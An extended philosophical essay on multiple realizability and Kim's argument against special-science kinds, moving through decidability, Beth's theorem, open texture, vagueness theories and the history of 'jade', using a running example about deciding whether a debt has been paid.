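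Fodor had pointed out that replacing a predicate with an equivalent one can make a true statement of the form "it is a law that …" false. Pain might therefore figure in laws even though N does not. Kim answered that Fodor had identified a potential problem but not solved it, because Fodor still had to explain why being equivalent to a well-behaved predicate was not enough to make N well behaved.

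Kim's dilemma requires only that pain and N be equivalent in every world with our laws of nature, not that the equivalence itself be a law. Someone might also object that even this equivalence cannot hold, because a mixed disjunction has no place in a law, but Block calls this objection a red herring. If it is a law that metals expand when heated, then in every world with our laws, metals either expand when heated or are made of green cheese. That longer statement has no exceptions in those worlds, even though nobody would call it a law.

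Block found a gap in Kim's use of projectibility. Projectibility is usually understood to depend on what people are justified in believing, and someone who did not know that pain and N always go together could be justified in projecting claims about one but not the other. So Kim needs an objective notion, on which evidence supports a claim to a certain degree whether or not anyone knows that it does. Block granted that such a notion is available.

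Kim also argued more directly against functionalists who describe pain as a second-order property, the property of having some other property with a certain causal role. If Nh, Nr and Nm are the only properties with that role, then having one of them is the same as having N. The property is still disjunctive, even though the functionalist's description doesn't list the disjuncts.

Block compares pain to dormitivity, the property of having some chemical property that causes sleep. Secobarbital and diazepam, two quite different sleeping drugs, both have it. If a laboratory tested only samples of secobarbital and found that all of them caused cancer, then by Kim's reasoning it would have no grounds to expect the same of diazepam. On Kim's view, there is no science of pain in general, just as there is no science of dormitivity.

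Block reports a counterexample from physics suggested by the philosopher Hartry Field. Rigidity figures in the laws of mechanics, yet glass and ice are rigid because of different internal forces, so rigidity looks like a multiply realized kind. Block thought Kim had an answer. The laws of mechanics concern ideal rigidity, which is purely geometrical. A body is ideally rigid if every point in it stays at a constant distance from every other. Glass and ice have this property, at least approximately, but they do not realize it by different mechanisms in the relevant sense. How they break down does depend on their internal forces, but there may be no general laws about that.

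### The argument from causal powers

Kim's other argument concerns what a state can bring about. It relies on two principles, which he named:

- *Causal individuation of kinds*: things belong to the same scientific kind insofar as they have similar causal powers.
- *Causal inheritance*: when a physical state realizes a mental property on a given occasion, that instance of the property has the same causal powers as the physical state.

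By causal inheritance, a human pain has the powers of Nh and a Martian pain has the powers of Nm. These powers differ because the realizers are assumed to have different effects. By causal individuation, the two pains belong to different kinds, while two human pains, both realized by Nh, belong to the same kind. Pain therefore divides into as many kinds as it has realizers.

Causal inheritance applies only to instances. It does not identify the powers of pain in general with those of any one physical state, an identity that multiple realizability would rule out. Kim defended the principle by arguing that if a pain had powers beyond those of its realizer, the extra powers would appear at the higher level and nothing physical could account for them. The pain might then cause physical events in ways that physics could not explain, and Kim expected no serious physicalist to accept this.

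The argument would split payment in the same way. Ann's two notes can blow out of Bo's hand, or a thief can take them from his wallet, whereas a computer fault at the bank can delay her transfer. If payments inherit powers as different as these, they belong to different kinds by Kim's principles.

Kim thought his two arguments were closely related. Causal powers involve laws, and laws are projectible regularities, so a category that does not support projection cannot be a causal kind. He admitted that this reasoning was rough and did not work it out in detail.

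### What Kim left in place

Kim did not conclude that psychology is a pseudoscience. He thought that it could reduce to physical science separately for each type of creature, and he called this local reduction. In place of a bridge law linking pain to one physical state everywhere, he proposed restricted laws of this form:

- If a system belongs to species or structure type S, it has mental property M if and only if it has physical property P.

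One such law would link human pain to Nh and another would link Martian pain to Nm. Human psychology, reptilian psychology and Martian psychology could each be a science, with its own physical explanation. We could combine these sciences into a psychology of all creatures, but we would have to be careful about drawing inferences across them.

Each restricted law gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a mental state in one type of creature. Other philosophers had required only that a realizer be sufficient for the property it realizes. Kim replied that someone building a creature with a certain psychology has to control both when each mental state occurs and when it does not, and so needs a condition that is necessary too. Such a condition would let a translator answer "no" as well as "yes".

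Brains differ even within a species, and injury or growth can change the realizers in a single individual. Kim replied that neuroscientists look for mechanisms common to normal members of a species, which they would hardly do if they expected huge differences between individuals. He added that even if the differences were huge, each individual would still have some physical structure that determined their psychology, and local reduction would hold for that structure. Block traced this retreat from pain to human pain, then to "Ned-pain", and finally "Ned-pain-now".

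The same treatment is harder to apply to payments, because one society uses several means of payment at once. Ann can choose to pay with notes or by transfer on the same afternoon, under the same laws and with the same bank. Kim allowed a restricted law to have a disjunction on its physical side, in case a single system uses alternative mechanisms. A restricted law for payments in Ann's town could therefore be true, but it would still contain a list, though a shorter one than the list for all payments.

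Local reduction leaves open what happens to pain in general. Kim sketched two possibilities. One is to accept disjunctive properties and say that pain is one of them. Although no single neural state accompanies every pain, "a creature is in pain if and only if it is in Nh or Nr or Nm" may still be true, and someone who accepts disjunctive properties can treat it as an account of what pain is. Human and Martian pains then have something in common, since both fall under the disjunction.

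Block asked whether reducing pain to a disjunction would explain anything. Suppose each case of a psychological law has a physical explanation, but different cases have different ones. Block said the law has then been reduced in one sense but not in another, because no single explanation covers all the cases. He did not think the word "reduction" mattered much, but he pointed out that deducing a psychological law from its physical counterpart explains little if physicists had to do psychology to find that counterpart.

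Kim's other option is to keep the concept of pain but deny that it picks out a property in the world. Concepts, as he used the term, are something like the meanings of predicates, while properties are features of things themselves. Being water and being H2O are arguably one property, but the concepts differ, since Socrates had the concept of water but not the concept of H2O. A concept might also match no property at all. English speakers agree well enough on when to call a stone jade, which gives them a concept of jade even if jade is not a kind in nature.

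Kim distinguished this second option from the view that nobody is ever in pain. People would still be in pain, and there would still be human pains and canine pains. Chemists gave up phlogiston because it did not exist, but tables exist even though there are no laws about tables as such. Kim grouped pain with tables and jade. He recommended neither option and described both as troubling.

### Fodor's reply in 1997

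Fodor answered in *Special sciences: Still autonomous after all these years* (1997) that jade and pain are not alike. According to Block, he distinguished closed disjunctions from open ones. Jade is a closed disjunction because nothing could be jade except the substances that actually are, which as far as we know are jadeite and nephrite. Pain is an open disjunction because a silicon creature could be in pain even if no such creature ever exists. Fodor thought Kim's argument depended on ignoring this difference.

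Fodor was probably right that the disjunction of pain's realizers is open and that of jade is closed, but this difference does not answer Kim. His dilemma does not depend on the comparison with jade. It needs only the premise that pain and the full disjunction of its possible realizers always occur together. The difference may even strengthen Kim's case because, as Block pointed out, an open disjunction seems less likely to be projectible than a closed one. Block also doubted that jade is closed. If geologists found a new stone with all the visible properties of jade, we might well count it as a third type.

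Fodor also repeated his point that the special sciences find reliable regularities across physically unlike mechanisms. If such regularities exist, unlike realizers do not always behave in unlike ways. But Fodor admitted that he did not know why the regularities exist, and he expected to find out only the day before he worked out "why there is anything at all" (quoted in Loewer 2009, *Why Is There Anything Except Physics?*).

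Loewer separates two versions of the view that the special sciences are autonomous. On the metaphysical version, which he attributes to Fodor, physical facts and laws do not settle which higher-level kinds and laws exist. Loewer finds this immensely implausible, because physics already determines how the particles in an economy move, or at least the chances of each movement. It is hard to see what would make the particles also conform to an additional economic law. On the weaker version, physics fixes all the regularities, while economists and biologists describe some of them in their own vocabularies and test them with their own evidence. A biologist can have good evidence for Mendel's laws of heredity without knowing how physics makes them true.

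The lighter version answers Kim on projectibility if some of these regularities do extend across unlike realizers, but it cannot show by itself that they do. Showing this requires a reason to expect unlike mechanisms to have similar effects, and Fodor did not offer one. Physicists can sometimes provide such a reason. They use the term "universality" for behaviour shared by materials with different microscopic structures, and physics itself may explain why the differences do not matter. Franklin (2022), in *Explaining the Autonomy of the Special Sciences*, makes a similar claim about biology. Using the nerve signal as his case study, he argues that its autonomy from the motions of individual ions across the cell membrane is real, has an explanation, and is compatible with reduction.

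### Why unlike things can behave alike

Block challenged the premise that physically unlike realizers give us no reason to expect similar behaviour. His argument begins with what he calls the Disney Principle. In Walt Disney's films teacups think and talk, but in the real world anything that thinks needs more structure than a teacup. The laws of nature limit how something that can do a complicated job can be made, so the possible realizers are at least somewhat alike. Block guessed, for example, that nothing made entirely of gas or liquid could think.

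Natural selection, learning and design also produce similarities. Pens differ in their materials and how they work, but a pen that dissolved in its own ink would be useless, so someone who has examined many pens can predict that the next one won't dissolve in its ink. Eyes that evolved separately all have to carry light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information in it. Evolution may produce deep similarities without selecting for them if there are only a few ways of building an eye.

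Block distinguished the properties that result from these pressures and limits from those peculiar to one realizer. During the Second World War, pilots in unpressurized planes sometimes felt pain again from old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. Air force dentists called this aerodontalgia. Evolution probably didn't select for it, and there is little reason to expect it in a creature with a different nervous system. Similarly, people who have lost a hand may feel the missing hand when someone touches their cheek, because the cheek and the hand send signals to neighbouring areas of the brain, and we have no grounds to project that to Martians.

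Block's main example of a property that does project comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard. Someone who enjoys an unfamiliar fruit and reaches for another is more likely to choose a similar one. Shepard found that the probability of treating a new item like the old one falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them in an abstract psychological space. If one step away halves the probability, two steps reduce it to a quarter and three steps to an eighth. The same type of curve fitted pigeons' perception of colour and people's perception of Morse code. Shepard also showed that, given some simple assumptions about a creature's needs and environment, a good engineer would build it to generalize in this way. Block expected the same curve in the next evolved creature anyone studied, and even in a general-purpose artificial one.

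Comparing pigeons with people is a fairly weak test, because they have a common ancestor and both have brains made of neurons. The engineering argument gives stronger support, since it would apply to a creature made of any material. But as Block acknowledged, researchers could discover much of this regularity by thinking about the problem, without many experiments, so it may not be typical of what psychologists study.

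If Block is right, whether something is a kind is a matter of degree and depends on which property we want to project. Perception may be a kind for projecting how creatures generalize but not for projecting where they feel a missing hand. Even jade does not quite fit Kim's description. Jadeite and nephrite look alike, there are a limited number of ways to make a stone look like that, and any real resemblance makes another slightly more likely. In the numerical illustration, green samples of jadeite might raise the probability that nephrite is green from 0.5 to 0.55, where Kim would leave it at 0.5. A well-understood common cause could justify a probability closer to 0.9.

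Block supports this with a logical point from Donald Davidson. A thing is *grue* if it is green and discovered before 2000, or blue and not discovered before then. "All emeralds are grue" is not projectible, because green emeralds found before 2000 give no reason to expect blue ones afterwards. An *emerire* is an emerald discovered before 2000 or a sapphire not discovered before then. Both terms are artificial, but "all emerires are grue" is arguably projectible. Projectibility is therefore a property of whole hypotheses, and it is a mistake to ask whether a predicate such as "pain" or "payment" is projectible in general.

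This seems to me no longer a dispute about all-or-nothing kinds.

Whether Kim's objection succeeds depends on which effects of payment or pain have an explanation that covers all the realizers. Any means of payment has to make it hard for a buyer to pay two people with the same money. Shells and notes do this because the buyer can hand them over only once, and a bank does it by reducing the buyer's balance. Someone who has studied shells, notes and transfers therefore has some reason to expect the same of a new means of payment, but no reason to expect it to burn as paper does.

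Block's reply succeeds against the claim that mixed realizers can never support projection. It does not show how far projection extends, and he said that nobody knows how strong the natural limits are. He also warned that stories about selection are easy to make up. For example, one could say that evolution would make pain distracting so that a creature attends to an injury, but a person with a sprained ankle who is running from a bear would do better to think about the bear. Rosenberg's point about selection is another reason for caution, because a regularity that depends on the present solutions to a problem may fail when a new solution appears.

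### Sharing some causal powers but not all

McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, found an ambiguity in Kim's argument from causal powers, in the step from causal inheritance to separate kinds. Kim said that pains with different realizers must go into distinct kinds. This could mean that *some* correct way of classifying things by their causal powers separates them, or that *every* such way does. Causal inheritance supports at most the weaker claim, but Kim's conclusion requires the stronger one.

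McClamrock argued that the stronger claim is false. Astronomers who study orbits classify bodies by mass, position and movement, and ignore what the bodies are made of. They still classify by causal powers, but only by some of them, so a rocky planet and an icy one can belong to the same kind, although a chemist would separate them. This does not require any higher-level power that doesn't come from lower-level ones.

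A variable in a computer program is a closer parallel to payment. McClamrock pointed out that while a program runs, the same variable may move between places in memory, sit in a cache or on a disk, and change from a compressed format to an uncompressed one. These physical states implement the variable because of what they do in the program as a whole, and they typically share no physical property that distinguishes them from the states that implement other variables. He conceded that jade is not an interesting causal kind, but thought it a degenerate example from which to draw conclusions about the sciences.

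Other philosophers have turned the idea of partly shared powers into a theory of realization. In the unpublished manuscript *The Subset View of Realization*, Towl names Lenny Clapp, Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson among the theory's defenders. On this view, a physical property realizes a mental one when the mental property's powers are a subset of the physical property's powers. Suppose pain has the powers E and F. A human neural state with the powers A, B, C, D, E and F could realize it, and so could a Martian state with the powers E, F, G and H. The human state might also have the power to drive a current through an electrode, but that would not be one of pain's powers.

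Towl quotes another version of the causal inheritance principle, in which Kim allowed that the powers of a mental instance might be only a subset of its realizer's. This still fits the idea behind the principle, since each pain gets all its powers from its realizer. But human and Martian pains can then share the powers that matter for being pain, so it no longer follows that they belong to different kinds.

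But not every shared set of powers makes a kind. A coffee cup can leave a round mark in clay and look ivory in ordinary light. Other objects have both powers, but few people would think that they and the cup form a kind. Towl calls such collections spurious kinds and suggests that real kinds involve powers that go together in a projectible way. The subset view therefore answers the argument from causal powers, but it doesn't show that pain and payment are projectible.

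Towl takes from the philosopher D. Gene Witmer some examples of mixed classes that seem to pass. "All products of such-and-such a company sell well" could gain support from its instances even if the company makes both refrigerators and telephones, because the products share the process that produced them and brought them to market. Payments may be similar. Courts and creditors treat notes and transfers alike in closing a debt, so what they do after one form of payment can be evidence of what they will do after another. This holds only while the institutions continue to treat them alike, and the evidence would not carry over to a country whose courts recognised only cash.

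### Whether one science can cover every realizer

Millikan (1999), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, takes a position close to Kim's. She argues that if psychological predicates name multiply realized functional properties, no single science can study everything that has those properties, so human, ape, Martian and robot psychology would have to be different sciences.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence about projection supports. If Shepard's curve holds for creatures that are built differently because they face the same problem, then their psychologies share at least one generalization. That does not make a complete science, and Block agreed that there is no reason to believe in a science of all possible perception. He held only that perception can be both multiply realized and a scientific kind, which requires laws that cover many realizers, though not necessarily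 every one that nature allows.

The same limit applies to economics. Shells, notes and bank transfers differ physically, but people devised all of them for dealing with other people, who forget, cheat and change their minds in familiar ways. An economist who has studied all three has some reason to expect the next kind of money people invent to work similarly, but much less reason to expect this of Martian money.

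## Two ways in which a disjunction can be open-ended

Kim's argument does not depend on whether the list of realizers is open-ended, but this matters for a machine that has to answer questions. A list can be open-ended in two ways.

The prime numbers illustrate both ways. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. There are infinitely many primes, so any list of them is *unfinished*, even though every number either is a prime or is not. The status of the number 1, however, was once *unsettled*. Into the early twentieth century, some mathematicians counted it as a prime and others did not. No calculation could have shown who was right, because the existing use of the word fitted both practices. Mathematicians settled the question by agreeing on a definition that left 1 out.

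The list of payments may be open-ended in both ways. It is unfinished if people in some distant town pay their debts with an object the machine has never encountered. It is unsettled if someone invents an arrangement and nothing in the law, or in how people use the word "payment", determines whether it counts. The machine can resolve the first case by learning more about the town, but it can't resolve the second that way, because there may be nothing more to learn until people decide whether to call the arrangement a payment.

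### Listing and testing

Suppose the machine keeps a list of the physical processes it has learned to treat as payments. Like Richardson's one-way conditionals, the list can establish "yes" when something in the record of Ann's dealings with Bo matches an entry, but the lack of a match never establishes "no", however long the list grows.

A test for the function avoids this. Someone can find out whether an unfamiliar gadget is a corkscrew by trying it on a bottle, without a catalogue of corkscrews. Similarly, the machine might use its model of the world to work out, for each event since the loan, whether that event alone would have left Bo unable to win a lawsuit for the twenty dollars. If the test always finishes, the machine can apply it to the whole record. A thousand events at one second each would take about seventeen minutes, and if none of them passed, the answer would be "no". How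 the machine could learn such a test from examples is a further problem.

Computer scientists have exact terms for this difference. A set is *decidable* if some algorithm always finishes and correctly answers whether any given candidate belongs to it. A set is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm eventually answers "yes" for every member and never does so for a non-member, though it may run forever on a non-member. The semi-decidable sets are exactly those whose members a program could list, given unlimited time. One can check a candidate by waiting for it to appear on the list, but its absence so far doesn't show whether it will appear later.

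If a second program can print out everything that is *not* in the set, then the set is decidable, because when the two programs run side by side, any candidate must eventually appear in one of the two lists. The machine could try this with payments by also collecting processes that are definitely not payments, such as sneezes. But the method works only if every case eventually appears, and compiling a list from experience doesn't guarantee that. If the machine never encounters a certain means of payment, it may never answer "yes" about it.

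Some concepts have the opposite problem. Suppose a transfer counted as a payment only if nobody ever reversed it. If the machine saw the bank reverse Ann's transfer, it could establish that the transfer was not a payment, but it could never establish that it was one, however long it waited without seeing a reversal. The legal rules for cheques avoid this problem by tying the discharge of the debt to a definite event, such as the bank paying the cheque.

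### Rice's theorem

Computer programs are an extreme case of multiple realizability. A program that doubles numbers can add the input to itself, multiply it by two, or count up to it twice. Anyone can produce endlessly many more by inserting steps that do nothing, and all these programs have in common is what they compute.

In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property that depends only on what the program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

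The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that used the algorithm on its own code, then ran forever if the algorithm predicted that it would stop, and stopped otherwise.

Suppose someone had a reliable test for whether a program doubles its input. From any program M, we could build a new program that first runs M, ignores the result, and then doubles its own input. If M stops, the new program doubles every number. If M runs forever, the new program never reaches the doubling step and outputs nothing. Applying the test to the new program would therefore tell us whether M stops. Turing proved that no test can do this for every M.

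The same construction works for other properties if one replaces the doubling step with a program that has the property. This requires that a program with no output lacks the property. If such a program has it, one applies the argument to the property's absence instead.

Some of these properties are still semi-decidable. For example, one can confirm that a program outputs 4 on input 2 by running it and waiting. Confirming that a program doubles every number is harder, because no finite set of trials covers all the inputs. No algorithm can identify all the programs that have this property, or all those that lack it.

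The theorem rules out only a single algorithm that gives the right answer about every program. A programmer can still prove that one particular program doubles its input, often in a few lines. The theorem also allows an algorithm that is always truthful but incomplete, because it answers "I don't know" about some programs.

The theorem also does not apply to systems with finite memory. A computer with *n* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>n</sup> possible states. If it receives no new input, after at most that many steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself forever. So an observer with enough time and a larger computer could always find out whether it stops. This is of little practical help, since 300 bits have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, by the usual estimates. But the obstacle is then the size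 of the search, which a clever shortcut may avoid.

Questions about single cases are easier still. Whether a program gave 8 when someone entered 4 this morning is a matter of record, and so is whether Ann has paid Bo by Friday. Rice's theorem would affect their debt only under a strange contract, such as one that cancels the debt if a certain program ever stops on an ideal computer with unlimited memory. The machine could easily check whether the debt had lapsed by Friday by seeing whether the program had stopped. But no algorithm could determine, for every such contract, whether the debt will *ever* lapse.

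### Why dependence yields only an infinite definition

A short physical definition of payment would make a list unnecessary. But even if physicalism is true and the physical facts fix which events are payments, such a definition may not exist.

Philosophers use the notion of determination to avoid this inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* explains that the notion is meant to be weaker than identity or definability. For instance, the behaviour of individual people may determine the economic facts, even though two groups that behave differently can have the same economic facts.

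Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson made this idea precise in *Physicalism: Ontology, Determination, and Reduction* (1975). They held that "everything concrete is exhausted by basic physical objects" (quoted in *Ontological Physicalism and Property Pluralism*, 2000) and that the physical facts determine all the others, so two physically possible worlds that agree in every physical respect agree in every respect. But they rejected the claim that every scientific term has an explicit physical definition. They called that claim "unreasonably strong" (quoted by Kim) and cited Fodor's argument against it.

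In a committee vote, for example, a motion passes if more than half of the members vote for it, so the individual votes determine the result. With three members, Ann, Bo and Cy, we can define passing by listing the four winning patterns: all three vote in favour, or only Ann and Bo do, or only Ann and Cy, or only Bo and Cy. With 101 members there are 2<sup>100</sup> winning patterns, which is about 10<sup>30</sup>. If a committee can have any number of members, the list is infinite.

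We could in theory define payment the same way, by taking a complete physical description of every possible situation in which someone has paid a debt and joining the descriptions with "or". Every situation in which someone has paid fits one of the descriptions. Any situation that fits one of them is physically just like a situation in which someone has paid, so by determination someone has paid in it too. The definition is therefore correct, but it is infinitely long if there are infinitely many such situations.

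Kim suggested that we could talk about an infinite set of properties instead of an infinite disjunction. He also observed that any property can have a disjunctive description, so properties are no more inherently disjunctive than classes are inherently unions of smaller classes. The committee example supports this second point, since "more than half voted for it" and the endless list of winning patterns describe the same property. But only the first description fits into a finite machine, so a translator needs that one. To use it, the machine must be able to count votes as well as store patterns.

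A theorem that the Dutch logician Evert Beth published in 1953 seems to close the gap between determination and definition. It concerns theories in first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some" as applied to individual things. Suppose such a theory contains the word "payment" along with a physical vocabulary, and any two interpretations that make the theory true and match in everything physical also match in which things are payments. Beth proved that the theory then entails an explicit definition, a *finite* physical formula that applies to all payments and nothing else. If we can write down the theory's axioms, we can find the definition by generating proofs until it appears.

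So anyone who thinks that the physical facts determine payments, but that payment has no finite physical definition, must deny that a first-order theory captures the determination. Hellman and Thompson denied this. They required agreement only among interpretations that represent real physical possibilities, whereas Beth's theorem requires agreement among all interpretations that make the theory true, including unintended ones.

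The committee example shows that this position is possible. If our only non-logical predicates are "is a member" and "voted for the motion", we can write "at least five members voted for the motion" in first-order logic, and likewise for any other fixed number. But no single first-order sentence with these predicates means "more than half the members voted for the motion" for committees of every finite size, even though the votes determine the result in every committee.

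Beth's theorem is of limited use to the machine, because nobody has a first-order theory that determines in physical terms what counts as a payment. Even with such a theory, the resulting definition might be a long list of unlike alternatives, and there might be no way to test whether something satisfies it. For example, Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, even though "is a program that eventually stops" is a short and exact definition.

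### Cases that nothing settles

So far every event has been either a payment or not. Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian philosopher associated with the Vienna Circle, argued in 1945 that most of our empirical concepts do not divide all possible cases this way. He called such concepts "porous" in German. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), the philosopher William Kneale suggested the English term "open texture".

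In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Stewart Shapiro and Craige Roberts (2019) say that a predicate has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the predicate nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether it applies. One of Waismann's examples was a substance that looked like gold and passed all the chemical tests for gold, but emitted a new kind of radiation. Another was an apparent cat that grew to a gigantic size, or that someone could revive from death. We could call it a remarkable cat or a new species, and nothing we have meant by "cat" so far requires either answer.

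Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. When a word is vague, people may disagree about how many grains make a heap or where pink shades into red, but they know where the doubtful cases are and can make a rule for them. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. With open texture, we cannot write the rule beforehand because we do not know what will cause the doubt. Their example is the word "mother". People long assumed that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once two different women could do these things, the existing use of the word did not settle which of them was the mother.

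Waismann introduced the cat by asking whether he could ever be absolutely certain that there was one next door. This makes it easy to confuse a lack of evidence with a lack of any fact, and *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes him for not separating the two satisfactorily. If the animal next door might be a cleverly built robot, the machine lacks only evidence, which it can get by looking inside. But the machine may know everything about an immortal giant with a cat's anatomy and still have no answer, because whether the giant is a cat is unsettled. Shapiro and Roberts read Waismann as making a point about this second kind of case.

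Many philosophers would exempt words like "gold" from open texture. They hold that such words pick out whatever natural category the familiar samples belong to, so future science will settle the doubtful cases. Shapiro and Roberts take no position on this view, but they note that classification depends on its purpose. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a botanist has reason to group them with oranges. The exemption would not cover "payment" anyway, because people defer to courts rather than scientists on what counts as payment, and a court facing a new case may have to extend the rules as well as apply them.

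Suppose Ann owes Bo money. While Bo is asleep, Ann's program offers his bookkeeping program a credit for twenty dollars' worth of electricity. Bo's program takes the credit and cancels the debt in its records, though Bo has never heard of electricity credits. Ann has paid Bo only if she made a transfer that he accepted. Until now, people could assume that whoever accepted a payment was a person, either the creditor or someone acting for him. If no law, custom or agreement determines whether a program can accept a payment on someone's behalf, it is unsettled whether Ann has paid Bo, even though the machine has a complete record of what both programs did.

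Shapiro and Roberts describe several ways people deal with such cases. People may decide that the word applies or that it doesn't. The word may acquire two senses, so that accountants call Ann's transfer a payment and lawyers don't. People may also coin new terms, as they did with "gestational mother". Some open texture can remain afterwards, because another unforeseen case may arise.

Unsettled cases also limit Kim's remark that an open-ended list does not affect the metaphysics. If the list is only unfinished, there is still a definite set of realizers, and Kim can ask whether it forms a kind. But if some cases are unsettled, several sets fit the use of the word "payment" equally well. Kim could repeat his argument for each set, but he could no longer talk about *the* disjunction equivalent to payment.

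### What to answer about an unsettled payment

In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), Hartry Field proposed a way to understand words with several equally good candidates for their meaning. His example was Newton's word "mass". Physicists after Einstein distinguish rest mass, which is the same for every observer, from relativistic mass, which depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer. Newton said that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. He also held that a body's mass is the same for every observer, which is true only of rest mass. Field concluded that there was no fact about which of the two Newton's word denoted, and that it *partially denoted* both.

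Field called a sentence true if every way of assigning the candidates to its words makes it true, and false if every way makes it false. Newton's claim that it takes more force to accelerate a body of greater mass is true because it holds for both quantities, but his claim about momentum is neither true nor false.

In the same way, "payment" might partially apply to two sets, one with only what people accept and another that also includes what their programs accept. Before anyone used such programs, every actual payment belonged to both sets, so nobody had a reason to choose between them. On Field's account, the machine should answer neither "yes" nor "no" about the electricity credit. It can still truthfully answer that Bo's program has cancelled the debt in its records.

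Supervaluationists use much the same rule for vague words in general. Bas van Fraassen developed the logical technique in the 1960s, and Kit Fine applied it to vagueness in 1975. A sharpening is a way of making a word completely precise, and it is admissible if it classifies all the clear cases correctly. "Only banknotes are payments" is not an admissible sharpening, because it excludes bank transfers, which clearly are payments. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

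| Sentence | If only people can accept | If programs can accept too | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has paid Bo. | False | True | Neither |
| Either Ann has paid Bo or she has not. | True | True | True |
| Ann has both paid Bo and not paid him. | False | False | False |
| If Ann has paid Bo, so has Cy, who settled his own debt to Bo in exactly the same way. | True | True | True |

So an "either … or" sentence can be true even when neither half is. Some philosophers find this hard to accept, but it lets the machine keep the ordinary rules of logic when it reasons about Ann's debt. It can tell Cy that he and Ann are in the same position without saying what that position is.

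Supervaluationism works best once the doubtful case has been identified. To evaluate the electricity credit, the machine must allow for sharpenings that differ over whether a program can accept a payment. Waismann argued that we cannot list all such differences in advance, so a fixed set of sharpenings stored last year might not cover this difference. It may also be unclear whether a sharpening is admissible, in which case it will be unclear whether the sentence is unsettled.

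Timothy Williamson argued in *Vagueness* (1994) that such sentences are either true or false, and that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. One of his arguments starts from the principle that "Ann has paid Bo" is true if and only if Ann has paid Bo, and false if and only if she has not. If the sentence is neither true nor false, then Ann has not paid Bo, and it is also not the case that she has not paid him, which is a contradiction.

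Williamson explained our ignorance by how meaning depends on use. If people had used a vague word slightly differently, its boundary would have been in a slightly different place, but we would have held much the same beliefs about the cases near it. So even a correct guess about such a case could too easily have been wrong to count as knowledge. On this view the machine should answer "I don't know" about the electricity credit, and would be wrong to add that there is nothing to know.

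The machine could track how people use the word "payment" in much greater detail than any person could, so it might narrow down the boundary. But it would also need to know exactly how use fixes meaning, and nobody has a theory that specifies this. If Williamson is right, every event either is a payment or is not, so there are no unsettled cases in Waismann's sense. The list is still unfinished, and further investigation may never complete it.

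All these philosophers could accept an answer such as: "Bo's program accepted an electricity credit and cancelled the debt in its records. I cannot tell you whether that counts as paying Bo." They would disagree only about the reason. If someone insists on a plain "yes" or "no", Field and the supervaluationists would say that neither answer is true. On Williamson's view, one of them is true, but the machine would have to guess which.

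A truthful machine also has to distinguish unfinished cases from unsettled ones. If it had never read the statute on cashier's cheques, it might wrongly report that there is no fact about whether such a cheque discharges a debt. If it treated the electricity credit as an ordinary gap in its knowledge, it might go on examining the two programs indefinitely. One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what information would change the answer. If the machine already has all the relevant physical facts, laws and agreements, and knows how people use the word, it has good reason to think that more investigation will not help.

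Predicting what people will decide would not be enough either. Suppose the machine predicts with high confidence that the courts will rule next year that programs can accept payments. It can report this prediction, which may be just what Ann wants to know. But "yes" is a true answer to the question she asks today only if the ruling will make explicit what the law already implied, rather than change the meaning of "payment". So it matters whether people who extend a word to a new case are making a discovery or a decision.

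### Decision and discovery in the history of "jade"

LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2004), used jade to argue that they are making a decision. Levy explains, in a review also titled *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, that LaPorte was arguing against Putnam. Putnam had imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical structure. He held that this liquid would not be water, because our word refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of our samples on Earth. He made an exception for jade only because he believed that the Chinese had always applied their word to both minerals.

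LaPorte thought Putnam had the history wrong. On his account, as Levy reports it, the Chinese word for jade referred only to nephrite for thousands of years. Then carvers encountered jadeite, which has very similar properties, and their long experience with nephrite let them see at once that it was a different mineral. They were therefore in the position of a visitor to Twin Earth, and according to Putnam's theory, they should have refused to call the new stone jade. But after some debate and uncertainty, they extended the word to it.

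LaPorte concluded that neither choice would have been a mistake, because the earlier use of the word left the question open. The carvers refined its meaning. He also compared topaz with ruby. People extended "topaz", originally the name of a yellow stone, to blue stones with basically the same structure, but they did not extend "ruby" to stones that differ from rubies only in colour. LaPorte still thought there were limits to such decisions. In his view, biologists could have decided that whales were fish, but they could not rightly have decided that whales were rodents.

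Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* goes further and expresses surprise that such decisions sometimes lead the public to change how it speaks. Levy was less convinced by the example. If Chinese speakers at least sometimes distinguished the two minerals, then calling both "jade" might be no more significant than calling koalas "bears", which people do without having decided that koalas are a kind of bear.

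The history gives some support to Levy's doubt. Hughes, Leelawatanasuk and colleagues (2012), in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*, report that large amounts of white to bright green stone from Upper Burma reached China during the Qing dynasty. They agree with LaPorte that the Chinese knew this stone was different from the nephrite of Hotan, in western China. But they add that the Chinese named the vivid green variety *feicui*, after kingfisher feathers. If the new stone had its own name and also fell under the general word for jade, the general word may have had both a broad and a narrow sense.

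Hughes and colleagues take part of the word's European history from the philosopher Ian Hacking's paper *The Contingencies of Ambiguity* (2007). In the sixteenth century, Spaniards in the Americas found people using a green stone, jadeite, as a remedy for pains in the side, and named it *piedra de ijade*, the stone of the flank. According to the American Museum of Natural History's *Jade by Any Other Name*, the American sources of jadeite had disappeared by the mid-seventeenth century. Europeans forgot the material and applied its name to the stone of the carvings then arriving from China, which was nephrite.

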